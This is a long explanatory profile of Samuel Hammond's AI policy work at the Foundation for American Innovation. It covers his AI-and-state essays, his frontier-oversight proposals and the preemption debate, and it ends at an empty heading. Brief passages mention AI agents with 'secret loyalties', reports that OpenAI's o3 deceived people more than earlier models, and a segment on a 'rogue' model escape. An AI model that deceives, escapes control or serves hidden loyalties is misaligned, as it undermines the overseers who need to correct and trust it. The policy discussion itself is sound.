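# Samuel Hammond's AI policy work at the Foundation for American Innovation

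## From welfare policy to AI: Hammond, his newsletter and the FAI program

Samuel Hammond is a Canadian economist who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a right-leaning technology think tank in Washington. He moved from welfare policy to AI in 2023. Most of his writing on AI concerns its effects on government. He examines how it changes the cost of monitoring people, striking bargains and enforcing rules, and how those changes affect institutions. He wants federal oversight of the few companies that train the most capable models, less regulation almost everywhere else, and an American lead over China.

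According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Samuel Hammond* page, Hammond studied economics at Saint Mary's University, Carleton University and George Mason University, worked for the Canadian government on regional economic development, and held a graduate fellowship at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason. He then spent several years at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, where he rose to director of social policy and remains a senior fellow.

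### Free markets and social insurance

Hammond's first publication at the Niskanen Center, *Toward a Universal Child Benefit* (Hammond and Orr, 2016), proposed turning the Child Tax Credit, which lowers parents' income tax, into a monthly payment worth $2,000 a year for each child under 18, with less for high earners. The existing credit missed the poorest families because it had a minimum income requirement, so the plan would pay families the full amount even if they owed no tax. Hammond took the model from Canada. In his summary for the center, he estimated the net cost at $97 billion, which he thought Congress could cover several times over by merging existing children's programs.

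The libertarian Cato Institute found the case for a single cash benefit compelling but warned against rushing into a new entitlement. It counted eight programs that Hammond and Orr would abolish, including the children's share of food stamps and five school meal programs. The plan's promise of no new taxes depends on Congress abolishing these programs, which it might not do because, as Hammond later wrote, narrow programs acquire lobbies. His example is the dairy industry's campaign against adding fruit and vegetables to a nutrition program for mothers and infants.

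He and Orr returned to the subject in *The conservative case for a child allowance* (2021), where they pointed out that the United States spends 0.1 percent of GDP on cash benefits for families, the lowest share in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They argued to conservatives that cash for parents would strengthen marriage, reduce abortions and lessen dependence on the state, according to a magazine profile reposted in RealClearBooks' *The Most Interesting Think Tank In American Politics* (2023). At a debate hosted that February by the conservative think tank American Compass (2021), Hammond drew on his memories of Canada under the Conservative prime minister Stephen Harper.

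Hammond set out the theory behind these proposals in *The Free-Market Welfare State* (2018). He starts from creative destruction, Joseph Schumpeter's term for the process in which new industries grow because old ones fail. He argues that voters who lose out can tolerate open markets if the state compensates them, but will otherwise demand tariffs, bailouts and job protections that damage economic freedom more than taxes do. He therefore sees social insurance as a way to keep markets free. In a note announcing the paper, Hammond (2018) called the American mix of free markets and thin income support fundamentally unstable.

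His main example is the "China shock", the import competition that destroyed nearly two million American jobs in manufacturing and related services after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In the worst-hit regions, disability insurance responded more than twice as strongly as unemployment insurance and trade adjustment aid combined, although it is a restrictive program that discourages people from returning to work. Hammond links the neglect of displaced workers to the later rise of nativist politics and to the presidential campaigns of Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump. He contrasts the United States with Denmark, where the government refused to bail out the wind turbine maker Vestas when it laid off about a sixth of its workforce in 2012. Hammond thinks the government could refuse because Danish workers do not depend on a particular employer for their security.

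He also compared rich countries and found that those with freer markets, measured by the Heritage Foundation's index without its measures of government size, tend to provide more income support. This is useful evidence against the idea that welfare states and free markets are opposites, but it doesn't show whether either causes the other, since wealth and competent administration could produce both. Sweden also fits his theory less well than Hammond allows. It already had universal social insurance when it turned to price-distorting subsidies, heavy labor regulation and partly socialized profits in the 1970s. He uses the episode to show that intervention hurts growth, and it may well have done so in Sweden, but the episode equally shows that generous insurance does not always prevent the political reaction he fears.

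### What he carried into AI

The 2018 paper mentions AI in only half a sentence, alongside robotics, as a larger disruption still to come, and treats it as a labor-market shock like the others. By 2023, Hammond's emphasis had shifted to AI's indirect effects on institutions. In the second part of *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series on AI and the state, he classed job loss and the danger from a superintelligence that does not share human aims as direct effects, and complained that people working on AI safety neglected the indirect ones. He described his research in the same terms in his December 2023 testimony to a House subcommittee, *White House Policy on AI*.

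Hammond's belief that a large change in technology forces a change in the state links the two periods. The economist Tyler Cowen argues in an essay that free markets make countries rich, and that rich countries then spend some of that wealth on more government. Hammond cited the essay in 2018 against libertarians who want market-driven wealth without more government. He returned to it in *The Narrow Path*, a 2025 interview with the Center for Humane Technology, while explaining how he had stopped being a "hardcore libertarian". He had come to think that property rights and the rule of law were recent constructions that in some cases grew out of stronger states. He saw industrialization as a package in which growth was followed by new harms, then by agencies to regulate public health and safety, and by welfare states for people who had lost their jobs through no fault of their own.

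Hammond expects AI to bring a change on that scale in much less time. He said in the same interview that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches skilled humans across most cognitive tasks, was quite near. Other writers prefer the term transformative AI, which is defined by the technology's effects rather than its abilities. LawAI, a legal research organization, uses it for AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

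An analogy with the industrial revolution cannot tell anyone which institutions will change, or how. For that Hammond relies on two ideas from economics and political science:

- **State capacity** is a government's practical ability to gather information, raise revenue, enforce rules and deliver services. It was already a theme of his at Niskanen, as the notes to ThinkCritical's *State Capacity And Economy (ft. Sam Hammond)* (2020), a podcast episode, show.
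- **Transaction costs** are the costs of finding partners, bargaining, monitoring and enforcing agreements. Hammond argues in the third part of *AI and Leviathan* (2023) that they shape institutions, so a technology that changes them should change institutions too.

This second idea raises a problem for his earlier work. His interview with Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, covered whether twentieth-century social democracy depends on twentieth-century technology. If it does, the welfare state he defended in 2018 may not outlast that technology.

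### Second Best

Hammond was already writing about AI in his Substack newsletter, Second Best, before he changed employers. Most of his longer arguments first appear there, and FAI republishes some of them. Reletter's directory page for *Second Best* lists 58 issues, all free, under the tagline "Imperfect takes with uncertain payoff". The name is also a term in economics, which Legal Theory Blog's *Legal Theory Lexicon* (2003) traces to a 1956 article by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster. They showed that when one condition for the ideal outcome cannot be met, meeting all the others may not give the best available result. Hammond reasoned this way at Niskanen, where he described occupational licensing as a third- or fourth-best substitute for the job security that unions used to provide.

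The newsletter's early issues covered a wide range of subjects, including a five-part series on what other institutions might learn from the Mormon church's success. In November 2022 Hammond published *Why I'm not (exactly) an Effective Altruist*, a critique of effective altruism (EA). EA is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and it supplied much of the early money and staff for AI safety. In a thread accompanying the post, he asked where abstract moral principles get their power to motivate anyone. He suggested that people evidently have some other way of knowing when to reject a crude utilitarian calculation, which makes it unclear what the theory is for.

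*Before the flood* (2022), Hammond's first long reflection on where AI was heading, followed on December 6, within a week of ChatGPT's release. In it, he credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with getting a great deal right by a crude method, extending exponential trends far beyond the data. A companion post on how to profit from AI was more cheerful and closer to the Niskanen papers. It treated the coming disruption of institutions as another case of creative destruction, possibly one of AI's greatest blessings if managed well. Both posts are on the reading list for *Samuel Hammond*, a three-hour episode of the podcast From the New World, which still introduced him as Niskanen's director of social policy.

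### The Foundation for American Innovation

FAI began in Silicon Valley in 2014 as Lincoln Labs, later Lincoln Network, originally to hold events where technologists and Washington policy staff could meet. It took its present name in April 2023. Graves and Johnson (2023) explained in *Lincoln Network Becomes the Foundation for American Innovation* that it by then also had a policy research team and a software development group, and that the founders no longer thought "network" described it. Its research covered government modernization, new technologies and competition with China.

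The Foundation for American Innovation lists its main donors on its *About* page, without amounts. They include foundations that usually support conservative and libertarian causes, such as the Bradley and Sarah Scaife foundations and Stand Together Trust, and the Hewlett and Packard foundations, which do not. Two donors have a particular interest in AI risk. The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with money originally from the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, and Coefficient Giving, which has roots in effective altruism, was called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Corporate supporters and event sponsors have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and the venture capital firm a16z.

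Some of the grants to FAI are public. Hewlett Foundation's *Foundation for American Innovation* (2022) records $300,000 over two years for work on Congress's technical expertise. Open Philanthropy recommended $552,500 for policy research and advocacy on AI safety in June 2023, two months after the AI program began. Good Ventures' *Foundation for American Innovation* (2024) dates a further $423,500, which Open Philanthropy labeled an "exit grant", to July 2024. AI safety funders therefore helped pay for the program's first years. The amount AI companies have given is not public, which matters because Hammond's proposals on frontier oversight would bind several of them. FAI generally takes no institutional positions and lets its staff disagree in public, so Hammond's views are his own.

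### From AI Policy to Super Intelligence Policy

The AI program launched in April 2023, the month of the name change, and Hammond joined as senior economist. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Activities Update, Q2 2023* (2023) describes the program's first products. In a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency then collecting views on AI accountability, Hammond asked it to reserve the strictest rules for the most powerful systems, especially those not yet built. He also asked Congress for more money for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. He and his colleague Jon Askonas wrote "Common Sense on AI" for the journal *American Affairs*, and the update presented the essay as a course between laissez-faire and "fearmongering about superintelligence".

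His title changed as the program grew. He was still senior economist on January 20, 2025, according to Metacast's podcast listing *Sam Hammond on getting government ready for AI* (2025). By April 8 he was chief economist, according to TBPN Digest's *Foundation for American Innovation economist Samuel Hammond* (2025). In August 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation listed him as chief economist and director of AI policy.

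On October 4, 2026, President Trump announced a federal AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune, connects the name to Trump's attempts to rebrand AI as "super intelligence". FAI used the phrase in the title of an October 21 article about a hotline between Washington and Beijing. On November 2, FAI renamed its AI Policy program Super Intelligence Policy, and Hammond signed the announcement as SI Policy Director. In it, he does not mention the task force, but he recommends that "this and any future presidential administration" adopt the same distinction between AI and SI.

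His stated reason is that "artificial intelligence" covers too much, from language models to chess engines and spam filters. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* he defines Super Intelligence as "highly persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts along multiple dimensions" and that may soon surpass people in every cognitive domain. He writes that the leading models already qualify by any commonsense definition, since they work in large teams for weeks, operate other software, exploit security flaws that went unnoticed for decades, and contribute to science. Chatbots struggled with arithmetic when the program began, he adds, but a model can now make a discovery worthy of a Fields Medal in an afternoon for a few hundred dollars.

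Superintelligence usually means AI that exceeds humans across cognitive domains, and in 2023 Hammond too used the word for something that did not yet exist. The 2026 definition sets a lower bar. It requires superiority in only several dimensions, without saying which or how many, and treats superiority in the rest as a future possibility. Hammond also keeps the older meaning, writing in the same announcement of "true Super Intelligence" as a matter of national readiness. The new definition distinguishes persistent agents from spam filters, but a legislator would need further criteria to write a rule from it.

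Hammond concedes that the underlying technology, large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data, has not changed much. But he draws on the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued in a 1972 essay that large collections of simple parts acquire properties that nobody could extrapolate from a few of them, so each level of complexity needs its own scientific laws. Hammond concludes that governing Super Intelligence by extending the last decade's arguments over social media algorithms would be a category mistake.

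The recent FAI work he lists gives his argument mixed support. Two items fit it well: the threat that frontier models pose to infrastructure and to public-key encryption, which protects most internet traffic, and the risk that agents on government systems might have "secret loyalties" to someone else. A third, on faster manufacturing in orbit, is more speculative. The fourth, on the difficulty of defining humanoid robots in law without also regulating Roombas, is an ordinary technology policy problem that lawmakers would face even with much weaker AI.

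## How Hammond expects AI to change government

Hammond set out his theory in *AI and Leviathan*, three essays that the Foundation for American Innovation posted on its website in August and September 2023. Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state, to which people give up their freedom to harm one another in return for order. Hammond uses the word for a state that keeps order through AI surveillance. He thinks liberal democracies could gradually become such states, but he considers it more likely that the United States government will adopt AI too slowly and lose many of its functions to private organizations.

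### The x-ray glasses

The series opens with a thought experiment in which everyone can suddenly buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing and also work on old photographs. The glasses might help someone spot a friend's tumor early, but a society designed around visible light would no longer suit its surroundings. Hammond describes three possible responses. People could change their norms and stop minding nudity, they could adapt with lead underwear and thicker walls, or the state could ban the glasses and inspect people to enforce the ban. He rules out everyone agreeing not to look, because each person gains from wearing the glasses whatever the others do.

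AI already does some of this. Researchers have used disturbances in Wi-Fi signals to work out the poses of people in a room, and models can identify someone by their walk or recover typed text from the sound of a keyboard. As models improve, they can also extract more from old recordings. Hammond also cites lie detection from a picture of a face, at more than 93 percent accuracy, but this example is weaker. If ten of 1,000 people are lying, a detector that is right 93 percent of the time about both liars and honest people would catch about nine liars and wrongly accuse about 69 honest people. Employers might use such a detector anyway, but it wouldn't make society transparent.

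Hammond expects the political reaction to AI misuse to resemble the one after September 11, 2001, when the United States tightened airport security and passed the Patriot Act. Americans got used to both. He thinks the country overreacted, and he expects dangerous misuse of AI to be about as rare as terrorism. But a few dangerous people can prompt rules that apply to everyone, and the security measures have remained even as the fear has faded. Travelers accept searches at airports because the operator controls the whole space and can turn away anyone who refuses. If AI makes ordinary places risky, Hammond expects more of them to control entry as airports do.

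### Why functions would move to private providers

In Part II, Hammond applies Ronald Coase's economic theory of the firm to states. Coase attributed the existence of firms to transaction costs, since a company does work in-house when dealing with contractors would cost more. In principle, people could own rights to clean air and negotiate with polluters, but so many bargains would be unmanageable, so the government taxes pollution instead. If AI agents can negotiate and monitor for almost nothing, part of the case for government provision disappears.

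Hammond uses farm inspection as an example in *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, The Cognitive Revolution's transcript of an October 2023 interview. An Agriculture Department inspector may visit a farm once every few years, while cameras and AI could watch it all day. A private certifier could sell the equipment together with its own standards, and shoppers might come to trust that certifier more than the government's stamp.

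Hammond thinks this has already happened in ride-hailing. Cities used to control taxi quality through licenses and exams. Uber and Lyft connected riders with drivers directly, ended haggling over fares and used ratings to remove bad drivers and passengers. Hammond writes in Part III that in markets like New York City, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years. He calls this a regime change in miniature, from a public commission to competing platforms with "social credit scores" built in. He finds the scores tolerable because a passenger banned by Uber can still try Lyft.

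New York doesn't fit the picture of a retreating state well, though. Its Taxi and Limousine Commission licenses the apps' drivers and cars and collects electronic records of their trips. In 2018 the city capped the number of new for-hire vehicles and approved minimum pay for app drivers. The platforms took over matching, pricing and much of the quality control, but the city still decides who may drive and on what terms.

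Hammond expects governments to fall behind for two main reasons. Companies adopt new technology faster, since they don't face federal procurement rules, judicial review or the Senate filibuster. Constitutional rights also restrain the state more than private firms. A suspect can refuse a lie detector test under the Fifth Amendment, but an employer could secretly analyze a recording of a worker's face. A federal law restricts polygraph tests at work, but Hammond thinks it would become unenforceable.

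Hammond also expects AI to increase the government's workload. He compares the effect to a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by sending it more requests than it can handle, though this overload doesn't require anyone to misuse AI. If everyone has an AI lawyer, he expects lawsuits to overwhelm the courts and commercial disputes to move to private arbitrators, whose AI judges can read terabytes of evidence in an afternoon. He also expects tax software to complicate returns faster than the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can audit them. In his 2023 interview, he described a friend at the Federal Trade Commission who was reading 40,000 subpoenaed emails by hand, on a team of 30 that policed competition in the whole pharmaceutical industry. He told the Center for Humane Technology that AI may produce far more candidate drugs, but that the regulator cannot speed up approval without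 Congress because the law prescribes the slow trials.

### The narrow corridor

Hammond takes his account of liberty from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. They argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. A state that is too powerful becomes despotic, while a weak one cannot protect its citizens. Hammond notes that Switzerland and Afghanistan both have mountains and strong local loyalties, but the Swiss cantons share a legal order, whereas Afghanistan's weak state let the Taliban impose order by force. Hammond, who was an anarchist as a teenager, concludes that weakening the state does not by itself make people free.

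New technology can push a country out of the corridor on either side. Hammond's main historical example is seventeenth-century England, where printing helped religious dissenters find one another and fed the disputes that led to civil war. He dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, but they had lapsed in 1641, and Parliament reimposed licensing in 1643. The correct dates fit his theory rather well, since they show how quickly a threatened government tries to restore control.

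*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) develops the idea for AGI, meaning systems that match or beat 90 percent of skilled adults across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The three are less certain about the direction of the danger than Hammond was in his 2023 essays. AGI could produce a "despotic Leviathan" by improving state surveillance, or an "absent Leviathan" if citizens and companies gain more from it than governments do. The same tools that improve surveillance also help people hide behind synthetic identities or intricate financial structures.

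They begin with individual officials. Earlier research on public administration recommended that AI act alone only on simple, repetitive decisions. An AGI could handle much harder ones, checking regulations, case law and outside evidence in parallel and leaving an official to approve the result. It might also be fairer. The IRS audits many low-paid workers who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for crude software, and the burden falls disproportionately on Black single mothers. Better software could examine the complicated returns of the rich. But it is harder to hold anyone responsible for an AI's decisions, because nobody can punish an AI. A flaw in one model could also cause wrong decisions in every agency that uses it.

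The structure of agencies could change too. AGI agents might fill the separate offices of a traditional hierarchy, or one system might replace the hierarchy and copy itself as needed. Bullock and colleagues warn that such a system could leave very few people in control. Human officials can refuse or leak an improper order. Forethought's podcast episode *liberalism forever* describes the same danger on a larger scale, where an autocrat with loyal AI bureaucrats and soldiers would no longer need a coalition of human supporters.

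Citizens might give democratic feedback through "digital twins", models of individual people that answer consultations or even vote on their behalf. One study the authors cite found that language models could simulate simple elections consistently in aggregate, which is much easier than representing a particular person. The authors also worry about manipulation, and about whether people who delegate their political judgment still govern themselves.

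Their safeguards include tools that analyze encrypted data without exposing it, research into how models reach decisions, and oversight of artificial bureaucrats by elected officials. They also want local trials of new democratic methods, and teams of people and AI in which the people supply judgment and accountability. They point to Community Notes on the social network X as a model of open, scalable governance. It favors corrections that users from different political sides find helpful, and it publishes its algorithm.

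These are reasonable measures, but they leave a conflict between oversight and speed. The paper says good governance would "essentially demand" widespread automation once AGI does the work better and more cheaply. An official who approves thousands of recommendations a day cannot think about each one, and slowing down to do so would give up much of the gain from automation. The paper does not settle which decisions should stay slow.

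### Laws written for imperfect enforcement

In a 2026 interview with Forethought, Hammond discussed how many laws work tolerably only because the authorities enforce them loosely. He, Bullock and Krier explain in their paper that cheaper monitoring lets a government enforce existing rules more strictly and watch activities it used to ignore. Minor offenses that police once overlooked could then be punished every time, and old rules could become oppressive.

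Their example is Tesla's 2022 recall of driving software that let cars roll slowly through stop signs. People often do this at empty intersections, and police use their discretion. With software, a regulator can see every instance and insist on a standard that would seem draconian for human drivers. The authors say the system learned to do this because Tesla had trained it end to end on human driving. That seems wrong for 2022, because Hammond himself said in late 2023 that Tesla had only recently been moving from separate hand-built components to end-to-end training. Tesla's engineers had programmed the rolling stop as a feature. The recall therefore looks more like ordinary product regulation, though it still shows how automation removes the tacit exemption that human drivers get.

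The authors think strict enforcement could help by exposing bad laws and creating pressure to rewrite them. This benefit depends on a legislature that can revise many laws quickly, and Hammond's argument about overwhelmed institutions assumes that Congress cannot.

### Would AI weaken the state?

Some of Hammond's evidence suggests that AI could strengthen the state. In Part II he cites the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who studied the American federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905. They compared places that railroads and telegraph lines reached at different times, and found that the bureaucracy grew as it became easier for politicians to monitor distant officials. AI should make monitoring easier still. Hammond grants that regulators might respond with far more detailed rules, but he also thinks agencies could shrink as compliance becomes automatic, in which case the number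 of employees would be a poor measure of the state's power.

He nevertheless predicts that liberal governments will weaken relative to the rest of society, because of constitutional limits and faster private adoption. The railroad era is evidence against the second reason, since private companies built and ran most of the American rail and telegraph networks and the federal bureaucracy still grew. Hammond's prediction requires the government to stay behind the private sector, not just start behind it. Yet he told the Center for Humane Technology that Washington has historically been a "fast follower" of the corporate sector. His best reply is that AI may move too quickly for that pattern to hold, especially where an agency needs a new statute before it can change its methods.

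Constitutional limits may also restrain surveillance less than Hammond expects. A guest of the political scientist Yascha Mounk describes a government that goes from a few thousand intelligence analysts to millions of AI agents. Watching an ordinary person used to cost more than it was worth, but AI cuts the cost to almost nothing without any change in the law. Governments can also buy or subpoena the data that private firms collect by monitoring people.

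Hammond's view of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting and modernization effort, fits this objection. He had thought that staying in the corridor would require something like DOGE, and by 2025 he called it a "huge mixed bag". It made useful repairs at the health department, where staff could not share files because their offices used different systems. But he also described it as using information technology to restore the president's control over the bureaucracy. That is close to what Mastrorocco and Teso found, and it strengthens the executive.

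His reasons therefore support a narrower prediction, that courts and regulators that must follow slow statutory procedures are likely to lose power, while intelligence agencies and the executive may gain it. A country could then have both of the failures he describes at once, poor public services and extensive surveillance.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) dispute that the path to a good future is so narrow. They argue that proponents of this view underrate the institutional forces that have sustained liberal societies despite earlier predictions of crisis. Bullock and colleagues draw on the same history, but they think past success depended partly on the technology of the time. They cite research arguing that factory employment gave workers power over elites by making mass protest more likely and harder to suppress. If AI replaces much human labor, that source of power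 weakens, and past recoveries become weaker evidence that liberal societies will recover again.

### The Part III scenario

Part III describes what Hammond expected if the American government changed little or not at all.

| Period | Main forecasts |
|---|---|
| 2024–2027 | Most online content is synthetic; media industries fight AI; offices automate; AI malware spreads; countries seek control of computing and networks; science speeds up |
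| 2028–2031 | AGI becomes possible by 2029; office job losses mount; frontier models face safety tests; alignment gets easier with scale |
| 2032–2035 | Three people can build a multibillion-dollar startup; courts and regulators cannot cope; private regulation spreads |
| 2036–2039 | General-purpose robots arrive; families leave public schools; Washington works mainly through contractors |
| 2040–2045 | The United States is a patchwork of private jurisdictions; engineers in a California "free city" switch on a superintelligence |

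The entry on science has held up best. Hammond wrote only that science "starts accelerating", and the mathematical discoveries he credited to models in November 2026 went well beyond that. The conflict with media companies also happened. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and Disney and Universal sued the image generator Midjourney in June 2025. Office use spread too, and Hammond said in 2025 that most congressional offices he talked to regularly used ChatGPT in breach of their own guidelines. His comparison with the corporate downsizing of the late 1990s is harder to judge, and the period has another year to run.

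Other early entries are partly right. Websites did restrict access to their data, but this was barely a prediction, since Hammond was already pointing to Reddit and Stack Overflow in 2023. American limits on chip exports and China's state-backed data centers show governments competing over computing power, but they fall short of the rush to nationalize it that he forecast. He also forecast that several AIs would infect computers as malware. An August interview with him in NonZero Newsletter (2026) includes a segment on an OpenAI "rogue" model escape, but an escape alone does not fulfill that forecast. Whether he was right that the "vast majority" of online content would be synthetic depends on whether one counts everything published or only what people read.

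Hammond's timeline put large teams of cooperating AIs in the early 2030s and superintelligence near 2045. In his November 2026 announcement, he treats both as already here, though he uses a looser definition of superintelligence. He had taken his date for AGI from the research group Epoch AI, whose "direct approach" estimates when there will be enough computing power to imitate human performance by brute force. The most likely year in that estimate was 2029, and the median was about 2036.

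Hammond predicted that alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, would get easier with scale. That forecast looks more doubtful. He defended it in The Cognitive Revolution's transcript by arguing that language models understand human concepts, that their internal representations may converge with ours, and that researchers were learning to interpret them. His interviewer, Gus Docker, objected that a model can say the right things without having learned the right goals. Hammond agreed that training on human approval is not alignment, and compared such training to breeding dogs that look guilty because the look earns them treats. He was also not optimistic about systems larger than all human brains combined.

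In 2025 he still said that the largest models were "vastly more aligned and controllable" than those from two or three years earlier. His host Aza Raskin replied that OpenAI's o3 model deceived people more than earlier models did. Hammond thought such problems could be solved, but conceded that the growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding results, would create new ones. Models have become better at following instructions, but this falls short of his forecast that the biggest would prove "eminently controllable".

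The forecasts that came true early complicate the essay's conclusion. Hammond concludes that the order of AI risks matters because weaker AI could destroy the institutions needed to control superintelligence. His scenario allows roughly 15 years between AGI and superintelligence for those institutions to decay. If the gap is much shorter, superintelligence will arrive while the government is slow and badly equipped but still intact, and the immediate question will be whether it can act in time. The bleakest later forecasts also depend on the government staying passive, so they would not count as failed predictions if Washington reformed itself.

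Hammond promised to describe a better path in Part IV, which does not seem to have appeared. When TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank, interviewed him about the series in March 2024, the episode notes linked only to Parts I to III. He had sketched this path in the 2023 interview as a "constrained Leviathan", a limited but capable government that adopts AI fast enough to keep up with society. The 2025 paper comes closest to describing it in full.

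Hammond's usual model is Estonia. According to Statecraft's *how to digitize the government*, Estonians file their taxes in minutes, can see whenever the government looks at their data, and never have to provide the same information twice. In the 2026 Forethought interview, Hammond discussed the United Arab Emirates as a preview of government after scarcity and called it "very westernized". One listener replied that the country is probably supporting a militia responsible for mass killings in Sudan, and that this makes it a much bleaker model for the future.

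## Oversight of frontier developers, deregulation elsewhere

In "Ninety-five Theses on AI" (2024), a list he published on Second Best, Hammond supports federal oversight of the companies trying to build AGI but calls most proposed AI regulation ill-conceived or premature. People in Washington often treat these positions as opposites. Hammond expects the gravest dangers to appear first in a few very expensive models, while the benefits depend on ordinary businesses and agencies being free to change how they work. He already held both views in May 2023, when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. The outline of *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), a podcast with the journalist Robert Wright, describes him as favoring the free spread of GPT-4 plug-ins, but not GPT-5 ones.

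### Compute thresholds

Hammond wants developers to run safety tests on models that cost more than $100 million to train and to disclose information about them. He would set a compute threshold, so that the rule applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do, but it is simple to measure, and few companies can afford enough of it to exceed the threshold. He denies that the rule would shut out competitors, because testing costs little compared with a training run of that size. He also thinks officials who doubt AGI is near should still want the information, in case they are wrong.

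Hammond thinks rules on how people use AI often reach much further than rules on the models themselves, even though they sound friendlier to markets. A hospital, a bank and a school may all use the same model, and a law on use has to say what each may do with it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and its risks, explained the reasoning in a point-by-point reply to Hammond's theses. To regulate use, the government must check on everyone who uses AI and make them file paperwork, whereas the developer alone can comply with a rule on the model.

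Oversight of frontier developers works for dangers that come from a model's general abilities. It doesn't help with the face-reading lie detector that worried Hammond in *AI and Leviathan*, because an employer could run one on a model far below any frontier threshold. For lesser harms such as deepfakes, he relies mainly on defensive technology and on institutions adapting.

Hammond had argued for a threshold before a House subcommittee in December 2023. In the *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* (2023), he praised President Biden's executive order on AI for requiring safety evaluations of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained on biological sequences. He called this in some ways the inverse of the European Union's AI Act, which he described as imposing blanket rules on the whole sector. This overstated the contrast, because the EU regulates AI by use,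 in areas such as hiring and credit, but leaves most ordinary applications alone. The final Act also puts extra duties on general-purpose models above 10²⁵ operations, a lower threshold than Biden's.

He also told the subcommittee that Biden's threshold was about 100 times the computation used to train GPT-4. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training computation, but Epoch AI estimates it at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That would put the threshold at about five times GPT-4's computation, much closer to existing models than he suggested.

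Any fixed threshold becomes outdated. As hardware gets cheaper, $100 million buys a more capable model each year, so dangerous models could eventually cost less than that. If the threshold is instead a number of computing operations, more companies can afford to cross it over time, and better algorithms make models below it more capable. Hammond calls thresholds a temporary measure, and he approved of the order's provision for the commerce secretary to update the criteria.

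The order drew its legal authority from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Hammond thought this was appropriate for models that could threaten national security. Mowshowitz agreed, mainly because Congress seemed unable to pass anything better. But the order proved easy to undo, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed his own order on testing frontier models before release. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* that Trump had canceled the signing a few days earlier because he thought the order might be too burdensome.

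### Old laws and slow agencies

Hammond opposes a comprehensive AI statute mostly because he thinks it is too early to write one. Laws fix definitions and procedures that suit the industries of their day, and in a period of rapid change legislators cannot yet tell what they are defining. He values deregulation less for the costs it saves now than for the freedom it gives firms and governments to adapt later. In his view, older rules written for other purposes obstruct commercial use of AI the most, and cheaper enforcement could make them even stricter.

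Hammond wants "firmware-level" reforms to the government's civil service, procurement, administrative procedure and agency structure. In his testimony, he said that the Food and Drug Administration approves around 50 new drug molecules in a typical year, and he doubted that it could handle 500, let alone 50,000. He also said that AI agents could soon file and appeal freedom-of-information requests automatically, so agencies would need AI to answer them.

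In 2023 he proposed fairly modest remedies. He wanted the government to approve common AI services once for use by all agencies, as its FedRAMP program does for cloud software. He also asked for a survey to find which of the nearly three million federal jobs were most exposed to AI, in order to make employees more productive rather than cut their number.

Hammond worried that Biden's new AI officers and governance boards would spend their time policing "phantom risks" from basic machine learning. He wrote in the theses that extra layers of review for government AI raise the risk of systemic failure. Mowshowitz replied that some of those rules do harm, but that having none would make systemic failure inevitable.

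They also disagreed about Congress. Hammond thinks it will have to legislate at a pace not seen since Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. Mowshowitz thinks Congress can't keep up, and would settle for a few big laws that let the rest of the government react. This is a difficulty for Hammond, who doubts that legislators can write a good AI statute while everything is changing, but whose reforms require them to rewrite procurement and civil service law during the same years.

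### State laws and federal preemption

Hammond advises states to modernize their own services, avoid a patchwork of incompatible AI safety laws, and set up regulatory sandboxes, where firms can try new products under relaxed rules. He wants safety rules for frontier models to be federal. If Congress preempted (overrode) state laws without replacing them, he would therefore get only half of what he asks for in the theses.

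In 2025 Congress considered a pause on state AI regulation that would have replaced it "with nothing", in LawAI's words. The Senate removed the pause by 99 votes to 1. Trump demanded a single federal standard in November and issued an executive order on the subject a month later, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026).

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, comes much closer to Hammond's combination. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states for three years from regulating the development of models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models, $100 million a year. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get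 far* called it the most serious AI safety bill so far, but reported that safety advocates disagreed about whether it was good enough.

The draft fits Hammond's call for oversight of frontier developers better than his call for deregulation elsewhere. Its ban covers laws aimed at development, so states could apparently still regulate use, the kind of rule he thinks spreads furthest. Preemption was still in dispute in December, when a Utah legislator, an industry representative and a privacy advocate debated it on a panel (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

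Mowshowitz mostly agreed in 2024 that states should stay out of AI regulation, but he made an exception for SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor later vetoed. He argued that somebody had to act and Congress would not. His main worry was that California might refuse to defer to a federal law once one passed. Hammond's thesis on states does not cover what they should do if Congress never acts.

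### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

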